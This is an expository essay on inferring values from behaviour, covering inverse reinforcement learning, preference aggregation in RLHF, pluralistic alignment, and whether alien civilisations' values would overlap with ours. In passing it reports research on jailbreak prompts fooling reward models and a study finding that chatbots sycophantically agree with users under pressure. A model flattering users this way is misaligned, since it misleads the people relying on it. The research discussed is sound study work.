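Behaviour supplies too few numbers to determine the preferences behind it. If a builder can be in any of 10 situations, with 3 possible actions in each, a complete record of how often it takes each action in each situation contains 20 independent numbers. Rawat and Rust count 321 in the rewards, beliefs and patience behind that behaviour. Researchers have to assume most of these to infer the rest. For example, if they assume that a professional tennis player wants to win the game, they can work out what he believes about the effect of serving to one side or the other. Similarly, an onlooker who knew how much Davidson's climber minded steep slopes could have inferred how confident he was of the view.

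Even an observer who knows a builder's beliefs and patience cannot fully determine its rewards from its behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that behaviour determines the reward function only up to a term that depends on the situation. Suppose the explorers add a bonus of 5 to their estimate of a builder's reward whenever it enters a mirrored room, and subtract 5 whenever it leaves. (If it discounts the future, they must spread some of the subtraction over its stay, but they can always make it cancel the bonus.) The new estimate predicts exactly the same behaviour as the old one, so they can't tell from the builder's behaviour whether it likes being in mirrored rooms. This ambiguity is fairly mild, because they can reduce it by watching the builder in several different environments.

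### One behaviour, three explanations

A worse ambiguity appears when the observer doesn't know how competently the agent pursues what it wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an agent as a reward function and a "planner" that turns it into behaviour. The planner contains all the agent's intelligence, biases and blunders. An observer sees only the behaviour they produce together.

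Suppose that whenever a builder finds a broken mirror, it repairs it. At least three explanations fit.

| Explanation | Value of repairing | Value of leaving it broken | How the builder chooses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rational, with reward R | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest value |
| Perverse, with reward −R | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest value |
| Fixed rule, with no reward | 0 | 0 | Repairs broken mirrors, whatever anything is worth |

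The perverse builder hates working mirrors and plans so badly that it always does the opposite of what would suit it. We can extend all three explanations to everything the builder does, and they will always predict the same next move. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. The one-line proof is that there is always a possible planner that ignores the reward function and produces the observed behaviour.

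More observation would not help, since the proof already assumes that the observer knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation. The explorers could therefore predict a builder's every choice and still not know what it wants. This matters when they try to help. Repairing all the mirrors in the galaxy would give the rational builder what it most wants and the perverse one what it least wants, while the third would be indifferent. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a result showing that, whatever a helper does, some reward function compatible with the agent's behaviour makes the helper's shortfall at least half as large as the worst possible.

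Evolution does not rule out the perverse builder, a creature that always thwarts its own wishes, because natural selection acts on what creatures do. A perverse builder that hated food would eat just as well as a rational one that loved it, and so would be just as likely to survive.

### Why the simplest explanation can be the wrong one

When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function, and argue that choosing the simplest pair favours the wrong answers.

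The fixed-rule explanation is about as short as an explanation can be. If a program specifies what a builder wants and how it chooses, a short extra instruction to work out what that builder would do is enough to produce the rule. Giving everything a reward of zero takes hardly any more code. The perverse explanation is the rational one with two minus signs added, so simplicity is little help in choosing between them.

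The explanation that people would accept as correct is probably longer, because it would have to describe human biases in detail. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of what these people really wanted would have to specify how much the digits distorted each price. The fixed rule includes the prices they offered but doesn't have to identify which part of each was a mistake.

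This last step is a conjecture. They argue for it informally because nobody has formally defined a reasonable explanation. The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the right explanation was a single character long, but she would need to know that explanation first.

### Assumptions that work among humans

People routinely judge what others want, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that we didn't get these from observation alone. The principle of charity is one, since an interpreter who follows it rejects the perverse builder from the start.

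They illustrate this with a poker game. Alice has a strong hand, but Bob has been betting as if his were stronger. She calls, perhaps because she wants his money and thinks she will probably win, or perhaps because she is attracted to him, expects to lose, and hopes to flatter him with a big win. In this hand the two wishes are exact opposites, yet both lead her to call.

Anyone who knew Alice would judge whether she wants Bob or money by how she responds when Bob flirts with her, or by what she tells her closest friends. In a later post, *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong accepts this but says it relies on our narrow idea of what humans are like. An agent could want Bob and yet behave exactly as a money-lover would in every situation, including these two. We ignore this possibility because no human is like that. Armstrong calls the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice",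 since a machine could learn the assumptions that humans already use.

A commenter on the post objected that the rules people use to infer one another's preferences are as hard to identify from behaviour as the preferences themselves. Armstrong's answer is to look inside the agent. Two versions of Alice might make the same move, one by calculating the odds from the cards and the other by reading Bob's manner, and we could tell them apart by their internal workings. He proposes that a preference begins as a mental picture of a situation, labelled as better or worse.

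But an investigator would have to know which parts of a brain are the labels. The commenter pointed out that someone imagining another person's point of view has that person's labels in her head as well as her own. Neuroscientists can ask human subjects what they like, but explorers scanning a builder's brain would need to tell a mark for "better" from a mark for "larger" or "already counted", and they might well have to rely on the builder's behaviour.

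These assumptions vary somewhat even among humans. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a comparison in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another experiment, people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. These differences are small enough that people still understand one another most of the time. With another species, the explorers could be wrong about much more basic things.

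To infer a civilisation's values from its choices, we would need to know, among other things, how patient it is. Suppose a builder passes up a store of fuel today in order to have a mirror in fifty years. If it discounts the future by 5% a year, the mirror must be worth at least 13 times as much to it as the fuel. If it discounts by 0.1% a year, as a creature that lives for millennia might, the mirror need only be worth 1.05 times as much. Skalse and Abate's *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that none of the standard models of choice is robust to a wrong discount rate or a mistake about how actions lead to outcomes. Their longer treatment, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), adds that no model of human choice will ever be free of error, so it is important to know whether a small error in the model leads to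 only a small error in the inferred reward. Some kinds of small error can lead to a large one.

Jha, Shi and colleagues (2026) tried the technique on another species in *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior*, which studies mice catching crickets and mice learning their way around a labyrinth. They found that the hunting mice switched between a small set of objectives, and their models predicted actions that the researchers had held back from the data. That success doesn't show that the mice have the inferred objectives, because the perverse and fixed-rule explanations would predict the same actions. The objectives are believable because we already know a lot about mice, including that they eat crickets. The labyrinth results are harder to interpret. Jha and colleagues describe the animals' internal rewards as changing while they learned, but a mouse could also want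 the same thing throughout and gradually learn where to find it.

### Pooling people who disagree

So far the observer has watched one agent, or agents she assumes are alike. The explorers will want to know what builders want in general, and if the builders disagree, pooling their choices creates a further problem. Researchers have studied this problem closely because it arises when companies train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators compare pairs of answers and say which is better, and a model learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer. The usual method applies the choice formula above to two options at a time and treats every comparison as a noisy report of a single set of scores.

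In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied what happens when people's comparisons depend on information the model doesn't have, such as who the annotator was and how they interpreted the instructions. They call this information "hidden context" and proved that, when it is present, standard preference learning ranks options by their Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. In their version, an option's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another option, averaged over all the other options.

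With two options, this is just a majority vote. Suppose that 60% of a group prefer A to B by 1 unit of utility each, and 40% prefer B to A by 10 units. Averaged over the whole group, choosing A benefits its supporters by

0.6 × 1 = 0.6

and choosing B benefits its supporters by

0.4 × 10 = 4

so average utility clearly favours B. But if everyone simply names the option they prefer, the data show A winning 60% of the comparisons, and the model gives A the higher score. The data would look the same if the minority preferred B by only 0.1, in which case A really would be better on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons like these, however many it has.

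Their example is a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less often. This saves most users a little time, but some low-income students never find out how they could afford to go.

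A third option can reverse the result without anyone changing their mind about A and B. Suppose C is a slightly worse copy of B, and the majority rank the options A, B, C while the minority rank them B, C, A. A still beats each of the others with 60% of the vote, so its Borda count is 0.6. B gets 40% against A and 100% against C, so it wins with an average of 0.7. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that a Borda count can reject an option that beats every other option head to head. Here it picks the option with the higher average utility, but only by luck, since adding worse copies of A would help A in the same way.

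The majority could also get A back by falsely claiming to prefer C to B, which would make the counts 0.6 for A, 0.5 for C and 0.4 for B. Voting theorists have long known that the Borda count rewards this kind of lying, so builders who knew how the explorers' method worked would have a reason to misreport their preferences.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that pooling generally recovers the ranking by average utility if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option. Pooling goes wrong when people disagree more about some options than about others, as they do about Pell Grants.

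### Recording how far people disagree

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest learning a distribution of scores for each option instead of a single score. They tested this on a dataset in which annotators had judged half of the chatbot answers for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. They measured how much of the variation in scores the visible text could explain. The result was 0.89 for the helpfulness data alone and 0.77 for the harmlessness data alone, but only 0.53 for the two combined. The method had therefore detected two different standards in the combined data without being given that information.

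They then tested it on "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A standard model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25.1% of these prompts. The best version of the new method cut this to 13.4%, while its accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. This version scored each answer near the bottom of its distribution, a cautious policy that avoids answers some people might strongly object to. Without that policy, the new method did worse than the standard one, so somebody still has to decide how to handle the disagreements that a learned distribution shows.

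Later researchers have asked how badly pooled comparisons can mislead. Part of the answer is that hesitation is informative. Put the two strengths of preference in the earlier example on a scale from 0 to 1, as 0.1 and 1, and let η (which is 1/σ) measure how decisively people choose. If η is 50, nearly everyone picks the option they prefer, and A gets 60% of the vote. If η is 5, members of the majority pick A only 62% of the time, because they barely mind which they get, while the minority almost never waver. A's share falls to

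0.6 × 0.62 + 0.4 × 0.01 ≈ 0.38

and B wins. The more decisive people are, the less their choices reveal about how much they care.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, survey work that measures the resulting damage as "distortion". This is the average utility of the best available choice divided by the average utility of what the rule actually picks, in the worst case that fits the data. For the Borda count, Gölz and colleagues had shown that distortion grows at least in proportion to η and at most in proportion to η². *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) has since lowered the upper limit, in a slightly simpler setting, to

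η × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

which is about 5.07 when η is 5. At that level of decisiveness, a Borda count could in the worst case deliver about a fifth of the utility that the group might have had.

Gölz and colleagues also proved that for large η, no rule that uses one anonymous comparison from each person can guarantee a distortion much below η/2. Nash learning from human feedback achieves roughly η/2. It looks for a mixture of options that no other mixture would beat in a majority vote. If a third of a group rank three options A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. Nash learning chooses each option a third of the time instead of picking an arbitrary winner. A rule with the best possible worst-case guarantee can still choose badly in a particular case. In the earlier example, Nash learning would always choose A, with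 or without the shabby copy of B, even though each person in the minority would lose 10 units.

Asking better questions may help more than changing the rule. Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per person can't distinguish a group in which nobody cares from one evenly split between passionate opponents, but that two can under fairly mild conditions. If both questions were the same, for example, indifferent people would contradict themselves about half the time and passionate people hardly ever. The time someone takes to answer can also indicate how strongly they feel.

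### Whose preferences, and whether to use preferences at all

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should use methods from social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, to decide whom to ask, what to ask them and how to combine the answers. Social choice theorists have long studied similar questions, and later results strengthen the case for using their methods. If everybody prefers one option to another, a sensible rule should rank it higher. Halpern and colleagues report that the standard method can fail to do so when it computes scores from a limited set of features, because it may get a unanimous comparison wrong in order to fit many others better.

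Some researchers avoid merging people's preferences into one ranking. Some sort annotators into groups and train a separate model for each. Others fit a set of models whose combined choices match the observed split, so in the first example, models that rank A higher would carry 60% of the weight and models that rank B higher would carry 40%. This preserves the disagreement, but the weights show only how many people prefer each option, not how much they care.

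In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three ways for a system to respect disagreement. It can present the whole range of reasonable answers, adopt a particular perspective on request, or give each answer about as often as a given population would. They offered evidence that standard training may make systems worse at matching a population's answers.

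Two papers from 2026 suggest that people can easily overestimate how well such systems do. *Whose Alignment?* tested whether language models could adopt the decision policies of different organisations. In one domain, models made about equally accurate decisions even though they differed greatly in how closely they followed a policy's reasoning, so checking the decisions alone would not have shown which values a model was applying. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* put two leading chatbots under pressure in conversation and found that they tended to agree with the user when they should have acknowledged a disagreement. This can happen even when a system represents the views of a population fairly.

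Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think much of this research has the wrong target. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), they argue that people construct their preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so preferences are evidence of those things and not what a system should ultimately serve. They propose that developers look for norms that people with different values could accept as a basis for living together. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people partly form their preferences while interacting with a system. A system that aims only to satisfy preferences could therefore succeed by changing what people want. The explorers might also change what the builders want, without meaning to, if they asked them about mirrors for long enough.

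This argument suggests that asking a builder for its reasons could help the explorers decide between explanations that fit its choices, much as Anscombe hoped to learn what was desirable about a saucer of mud. But they can use its reasons only if they can recognise them as reasons. They may not be able to do this, whereas people who disagree about Pell Grants can already do it for one another.

### What happens outside the human range

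All these methods allow people to want different things, but assume they differ within a common human range. Gölz and colleagues, for instance, give each annotator a separate reward function but assume they all choose by the same formula with the same η. If the explorers pooled human answers with those of a species that customarily pointed at whatever it wanted taken away, the method would record that species' preferences backwards. Training a separate model for the species would not fix this, because the model would still count pointing at a thing as wanting it.

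Averaging utility also requires one individual's unit of utility to be the same size as another's. People can make rough comparisons between themselves, since most of us have some idea how much worse it is to miss out on college than to read an irrelevant paragraph. But nobody has any idea how many of those units a Pebblesorter loses when somebody scatters a correct heap.

Methods that adapt to individuals rely on the common range most heavily. According to Halpern and colleagues, these methods can learn someone's tastes from a handful of choices because they describe everyone by the same few components and estimate only how much weight each person gives them. Suppose the explorers used such a method to study how Pebblesorters walk home, with traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery as the components. A Pebblesorter who preferred routes with a prime number of steps would sometimes take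 a longer route for a reason the model could not represent. The model would treat those detours as noise, and the explorers would conclude that Pebblesorters want much the same from a walk as humans do but choose their routes rather carelessly.

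## How much the values of separate civilisations would overlap

All the explorers' methods for working out what the builders value work better if the builders want roughly what humans want. By estimating how likely that is, the explorers could judge how far to trust a first translation. The estimate has two parts, which depend on different kinds of evidence. The first is how much two civilisations' starting values overlap, which depends on their evolution and history. The second is whether reflection would bring those values closer together or drive them apart.

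Let s be the probability that two civilisations start with substantial value overlap, k the probability that they would keep it after reflection, and g the probability that they would gain it through reflection if they started without it. The probability that they overlap after reflection is then

s × k + (1 − s) × g

Suppose two people agree about where values start, so both put s at 0.5, but disagree about how reflection changes values. The first thinks reflection tends to make values diverge and rarely brings strangers together, so she puts k at 0.4 and g at 0.1 and gets 0.25. The second thinks reflection leads most minds towards the same truths, so he puts k at 0.8 and g at 0.6 and gets 0.7.

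### Why aliens would probably count

In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), the American computer scientist Marvin Minsky argued that we could talk to aliens because limits on space, time and materials would push them towards thinking as we do. He reasoned that any intelligent creature needs ways to represent objects, causes and goals to manage scarce resources. He also argued that almost every evolving mind will come across certain ideas first because they are much simpler than anything else that could do the same job, which he called the sparseness principle.

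Marvin Minsky once tried to explore all possible computer programs, starting with the simplest. He and his student Daniel Bobrow examined the first few thousand. Many of these stopped or erased their data, and most of the rest soon repeated the same steps for ever. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by repeatedly making a string of symbols one longer. A different way of counting would have to be so much more complicated that a mind would find the ordinary way many times first.

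Arithmetic is also very hard to alter. If 139 and 145 are the same number, then 6 equals 0, and 4 + 5 equals 3. Mathematicians have uses for such a system, but it wouldn't work for counting a herd.

If Minsky is right, the explorers and the builders could start with arithmetic and perhaps go on to discuss trade. That would greatly help the explorers with prediction, but they wouldn't learn much about value overlap, since humans and Pebblesorters agree completely about which numbers are prime and still value different things.

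Minsky calls his own arguments very weak. He says they may apply only to the early stages of a mind's evolution, when creatures still worry about survival and control of the physical world, and that we may be unable to sympathise with what they care about later. He also expects sparseness to fail for complicated ideas, which can vary in many ways. If human values are as intricate as writers on the fragility of value believe, sparseness gives us little reason to expect aliens to share them.

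### Shared means and separate ends

One defender of moral convergence imagines a society that values paperclips for their own sake and another that values staples in the same way. Both would probably forbid theft and share out resources carefully, since these rules would help each make more of what it values. Their laws could be nearly the same even though their values differ, because each society wants the laws only as a means. Their terminal preferences would conflict when they had to divide a stock of steel, because the same steel can't become both paperclips and staples.

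A society that bans theft only because theft reduces its output of paperclips would repeal the law if theft began to increase that output, while many humans would still think theft wrong even if it made everyone richer. Explorers who found a familiar rule in such a society would need to know whether its members would keep the rule if it no longer helped them make paperclips.

Some human agreement may also be instrumental. Forethought points out that people with very different ideas of a good life all value health, wealth and autonomy, partly because these are useful for almost anything. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter will both want hospitals. But if each had enormous power, the first may end up producing undifferentiated bliss in minds with hardly any preferences to satisfy, which the second would see as having little value.

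Natural selection complicates the distinction because it can turn means into ends. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) describes how this happens. An animal that eats poisonous berries dies, so selection favours animals that find them bitter and spit them out. Heylighen uses the psychologist Donald Campbell's term "vicarious selector" for the sense of taste, because it makes the animal reject the berry before the poison can kill it. Avoiding bitter food helped the animal's ancestors to reproduce, but the animal avoids it simply because it dislikes the taste, without reasoning about how many descendants it will have.

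Every living thing has to take in resources, get rid of waste and repair damage, so species that faced these same problems could have acquired some of the same terminal preferences. It would be surprising if the builders, or whatever creatures first made them, had no aversion to injury or hunger.

### Bees with a conscience

Many species also face the problem of living together. The introduction to a set of essays on evolution and morality in the journal The New Atlantis (2017) reports that altruism and cooperation are critical to success in nature. It is hard to imagine a creature building a spaceship alone, so the builders probably had ancestors with some motive to help one another.

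Whom they would want to help depends partly on how they reproduce. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that selection tends to favour helping a relative when

r × b > c

where c is what the help costs the helper in offspring, b is what the relative gains, and r measures how closely the two are related. For human siblings r is 1/2, so the benefit must be more than twice the cost. Bees inherit their genes differently. If the queen has mated only once, a worker's r is 3/4 for her sisters and 1/4 for her brothers, so the benefit to a sister need be only 1.33 times the cost, but the benefit to a brother must be four times the cost. (Honeybee queens mate with many males, and biologists disagree about how much of bee life this arithmetic explains.) The same rule can produce quite different loyalties.

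In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin imagined people reared under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees. Unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, as worker bees do, mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering. Darwin thought that these people would still have some feeling of right and wrong. They would understand what it is to have a duty, but they would be as appalled by our duties as we are by theirs.

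The philosopher Michael Ruse put the problem more bluntly in "Is Rape Wrong on Andromeda?", an essay in the same 1985 volume as Minsky's. His general view of ethics suggests an answer. He and the biologist Edward O. Wilson remarked in 1985 that ethics is an illusion that natural selection put in place to make us good cooperators, and a later paper by Ruse opens with that remark. On this view, what a species condemns depends on how its members need to cooperate. The question about rape could hardly arise for a species that releases its eggs and sperm into the sea.

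In *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science*, Ruse and Wilson complain that philosophers treat ethical premises like mathematical propositions, true whatever our evolutionary history. Ruse and Wilson find it easy to conceive of an intelligent species that considers cannibalism or killing one's parents highly moral. Ruse's *Evolutionary Theory and Christian Ethics* concludes that Darwinism points to an essential relativism about morality. Ruse and Wilson establish that evolution doesn't guarantee overlap between civilisations' values, but they don't show that a species with such different values would be common. Estimating the overlap would also require knowing how often evolution produces it.

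Sharon Street, an American philosopher, used similar cases in 2006 to attack moral realism. If we had evolved more like lions, she suggested, men might often feel that circumstances called for killing another male's offspring. If we had evolved like social insects, we might care overwhelmingly about the community and only faintly about our own survival. Her argument, known as the Darwinian dilemma, starts from the claim that natural selection has strongly shaped our values. Realists must say whether selection was related to moral truth. If it wasn't, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if our values were mostly correct. If it was, realists must claim that our ancestors left more descendants because they perceived moral truths. Street thinks a better explanation is that parents who cared for their children had more surviving children, whether or not moral truths exist.

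Her argument affects how much overlap even realists should expect. If selection rewards useful attitudes rather than true ones, the existence of correct values is no reason to expect two species to start with them. They could still start with the same values if the same attitudes were useful to both.

Erik Wielenberg, a philosopher who believes in moral truths, thinks Street's imagined species may not be real possibilities. *Would AI and Aliens be Moral in a Godless Universe?*, an essay from IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, explains his reasons. Human children depend on adults for many years, which requires lasting bonds between parents and help from other adults. Wielenberg thinks this long childhood shaped our moral sense, so a species that moralises probably needs a history quite unlike that of lions or bonobos. Social insects are so different from us that he finds it hard to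 say whether the laws of nature would allow an insect with moral opinions.

If a species needs a long childhood to learn enough to build a spaceship, spacefaring species would resemble us more than social species in general do. That would be a good reason to raise s. But humans are the only known species with both long childhoods and spaceships, and a colony could perhaps keep its knowledge in a caste of old teachers who cared nothing for any particular child.

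Nate Soares, who in 2022 headed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, has suggested that humans care about strangers because of three conditions in our evolution. Our ancestors were social, so their success depended on more than close kin. They weren't clever enough to work out how each kind act would affect their reproduction. And they developed too quickly for selection to narrow their broad sympathies to those that helped them reproduce. He doesn't know how often all three conditions hold elsewhere. If any of them failed, a species might cooperate extremely well without caring about anybody outside its own circle.

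### Values that never add up

The definition of value overlap assumes that each mind can rank outcomes. Heylighen doubts that evolved creatures do this in any unified way. Evolution gave them a series of selectors that act on different parts of life and over different timescales. For example, pain makes an animal pull away from thorns, and the sight of a thorn bush makes it go around. Nothing combines the results into a single utility function. He thinks conscious reflection in humans resembles a discussion among the selectors.

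If this is right, no single number can describe how far two species' values overlap. The builders of another civilisation might dislike injury and cold much as we do, share some of our feelings about the young, and have nothing that corresponds to fairness. For some kinds of outcome, perhaps neither species has a settled ranking to compare.

Heylighen also argues that a complete utility function would be impossible to use. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, a chess player would face 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, sequences of moves. Real creatures cope by using their values to pick out the few possibilities that deserve attention. He concludes that intelligence can't be independent of values, and that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is unrealistic.

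The chess example doesn't quite support this. Chess programs play only to win, and they choose good moves by estimating which positions are promising, without following every sequence to the end. A paperclip maximiser could likewise learn to attend to steel, energy and rivals while caring about them only as they affect paperclips. It would need many instrumental preferences, but Heylighen doesn't show that it would need more than one terminal preference. His account of how evolution works is more persuasive. It implies that natural selection is unlikely to produce single-minded creatures, though engineers might still build them.

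Some of the predicted overlap would be unwelcome. Heylighen thinks competition for resources gives evolved creatures a drive to acquire them, and gives social animals a taste for dominance. Builders who shared our love of status would be easy to understand, but they might be our rivals because we would both want the same scarce things.

### Which civilisations would spread

Explorers are unlikely to meet a typical civilisation. Suppose a region contains 100 civilisations, of which 90 stay in their home systems and 10 settle 1,000 systems each. The 10 that spread hold more than 99% of the inhabited systems. Values that make a civilisation expand will therefore be much more common among the civilisations explorers meet than among civilisations in general. Values that lead a species to destroy itself early will be rarer.

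Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, accept that it may be futile to speculate about what advanced civilisations ultimately value, but argue that nearly all goals benefit from more resources. A civilisation that values happiness could support more happy minds, and one that values knowledge could generate and store more of it. They also expect expanding civilisations to be patient, because interstellar projects take so long that a civilisation that cared little about the distant future would probably never begin one.

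Their main hypothesis requires extraordinary patience. Erasing one bit of information costs at least

E = kT ln 2

of energy, where T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is here Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. The universe is cooling, so a joule will pay for more computation later. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a civilisation could eventually gain a factor of about 10³⁰, and suggest that we see no aliens because they are asleep, waiting for the cold. (Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel have since argued that the physics gives a civilisation no reason to wait.) The universe will take about 1.4 trillion years to get that cold, so the gain amounts to

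ln(10³⁰) / (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹¹ a year

A civilisation that discounted the future by even a millionth of 1% a year would rather spend its energy now than wait. But Sandberg and colleagues point out that a sleeping civilisation might discount only the time it experiences, and the wait could then seem to last a moment.

Civilisations that are patient and want resources can still want them for different purposes. Forethought makes the same point about a future human economy. People who care about the distant future as much as the present will save more, so in the long run they may own nearly everything. But they might want thousands of years of bliss for themselves, galaxies to keep as collector's items, or ever more shrines to their own image. The explorers could have told from the rebuilt galaxy that the builders were patient and wanted stars, but not what they wanted the stars for.

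Selection among expanding civilisations may also reveal a little about their terminal preferences. As space expands, the distant parts of a very large civilisation permanently lose contact with one another. Sandberg and colleagues observe that this matters a great deal to a civilisation that values knowledge shared by all its members, but hardly at all to one that values happiness or beauty wherever it occurs. The second has more reason to keep expanding, so explorers should perhaps expect the largest civilisations to value things that don't depend on contact between their distant parts.

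### Soares's guesses

In 2022 Soares estimated the probabilities of some of these possibilities. He calls the estimates rough, unstable and off the cuff, and gives them only because he thinks they are more informative than words like "unlikely".

He puts the odds that many advanced alien species are sentient, as opposed to few, at 1:2 or 1:3, which is a probability of 25–33%. This assumes that his ideas about consciousness contain no huge mistakes, and he thinks there is about a one in four chance that they do. In that case he isn't sure what to think. The overall probability could therefore be as low as

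0.75 × 0.25 ≈ 0.19

or as high as

0.75 × 0.33 + 0.25 ≈ 0.50

In principle, something can steer the world towards a goal without having any experiences, though many people would expect any species that can build a spaceship to be sentient. Soares gives the example of an imaginary time machine that performs random actions, checks whether the universe has filled with paperclips, and starts again if it hasn't. The machine would achieve astonishing feats of engineering without any thought or feeling. The example is much weaker evidence about what evolution tends to produce, because evolved creatures have no time machine and have to learn.

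Soares also divides aliens into those that resemble paperclip maximisers and those he calls brethren, whose lives may be extremely strange but which humans might, on reflection, be glad to have in the universe. He guesses that unconscious brethren are the most common, followed by unconscious maximisers, conscious brethren and conscious maximisers. As an illustration, if 30% of species are conscious, two-thirds are brethren and the two traits are independent, the shares are 47%, 23%, 20% and 10%, which matches his order. But if more than 70% were brethren, under the same assumptions about consciousness, conscious brethren would outnumber unconscious maximisers. His ranking is therefore fairly sensitive to the proportions of species that are conscious and that are brethren, and nobody knows either.

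He is even less certain about overlap itself. He thinks it quite possible that humans and aliens share almost no values, or that they share a lot. He is also unsure whether more overlap is better, because a species that cares about pain might prevent it or inflict it on a vast scale, whereas one that knows nothing of pain will do neither. He guesses that overlap helps on balance. He expects most aliens to regret meeting us, and many to be grudging trading partners that would kill us if we were weaker.

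He is more confident that evolved aliens' values would overlap with ours more than a misaligned AI's would, meaning a powerful AI whose makers failed to give it the goals they intended. Evolution shaped both humans and aliens by rewarding reproduction, and he expects each species' values to reflect different fragments of that pressure. The process that produces an AI's goals would have less in common with either species' evolution. He guesses that a universe run according to a random alien species' CEV would be much worse by human standards than one run according to ours, but much better than one run by a random misaligned AI.

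Heylighen's paper gives some reason to doubt this ordering. He agrees that machines lack the drives that evolution gave living things, but argues that language models absorb human values from the human writing they learn from. Alien builders have never read that writing, so if learning from it shapes a machine's ultimate goals and not only its output, the machine's values could be closer to ours than any alien's. Soares and Heylighen therefore disagree mainly about whether a mind can acquire human values from human writing without sharing the history behind it.

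### Whether thinking longer would bring agreement

Evolution and history determine only a civilisation's starting values, which later reasoning may change. Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, hoped that better thinking would remove much moral disagreement. At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he wrote that large numbers of people had only recently begun to study ethics without religion, so it was too early to give up on agreement. In *On What Matters* (2011), he tried to show that the best versions of three rival moral theories agree, and compared their defenders to people climbing the same mountain on different sides. He also claimed that people would have similar beliefs about what matters if they knew all the relevant facts, used the same normative concepts, reflected carefully on the arguments and were free from distorting influences.

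Parfit thought a great deal depended on this claim, because if people in such conditions still disagreed deeply, it would be hard to believe that any of them could recognise moral truths. However, he was writing about people, and one of his conditions, that everyone uses the same normative concepts, is difficult for aliens to meet. The Pebblesorters don't obviously meet it. If "correct" means "prime" in their language, they could reflect perfectly for a million years without confirming or refuting Parfit's claim.

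In a 2025 Forethought essay, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue against expecting convergence even among humans. People today may agree as much as they do partly because they have strong reasons to conform. The Mormon Church practised polygamy until the United States government put it under intense pressure. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Their agreement with other Americans is genuine, but it is poor evidence that independent reflection leads everyone to monogamy.

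People may also agree because they have done so little reflecting. Two walkers who set off from the same spot in different directions will still be close after 10 metres, but may be far apart after 100 miles. If two walkers begin a distance D apart and each walks a distance L in a random direction, the typical distance between them at the end (the root mean square) is

√(D² + 2L²)

Suppose reflecting on one's values is like walking in a random direction. Two humans start from the same spot, and a builder starts 100 miles away. After each has walked 100 miles, the two humans are typically 141 miles apart, and each is typically 173 miles from the builder. After 1,000 miles, those distances are 1,414 and 1,418 miles. On this assumption, after enough reflection, other humans would be nearly as strange to us as the builders.

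Reflection on values may not be so aimless. Humans probably share habits of reasoning as well as starting points, which would keep their values closer together as they reflect. Parfit would say that there are moral truths and that careful reasoning leads towards them. Agreement among people who have barely begun to reflect is compatible both with his view and with the view that reflection is aimless.

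Forethought also does not think that past moral progress settles whether the values of separate civilisations would converge. Many societies have moved towards democracy and equal rights, but people brought up in those societies will tend to see the change as an improvement. If another power had won the Second World War or the Cold War, values might have converged on something much more authoritarian. Even people who accept modern values can find exceptions to this progress, such as the slaughter of more than 70 billion land animals in 2025 by an industry that did not exist in 1900.

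The essay's central argument depends on whether moral realism is true. If it is, careful thinkers are more likely to reach the same beliefs, but the correct view would probably strike most people as strange, even alien. They might decline to learn it, or learn it and carry on as before. Forethought imagines a man who is choosing a birthday present for his partner and suspects that years of ethical reflection would convince him to spend the money on strangers. He will probably buy the present anyway. Estimates of k and g should therefore treat agreement in belief separately from agreement in what the two sides want.

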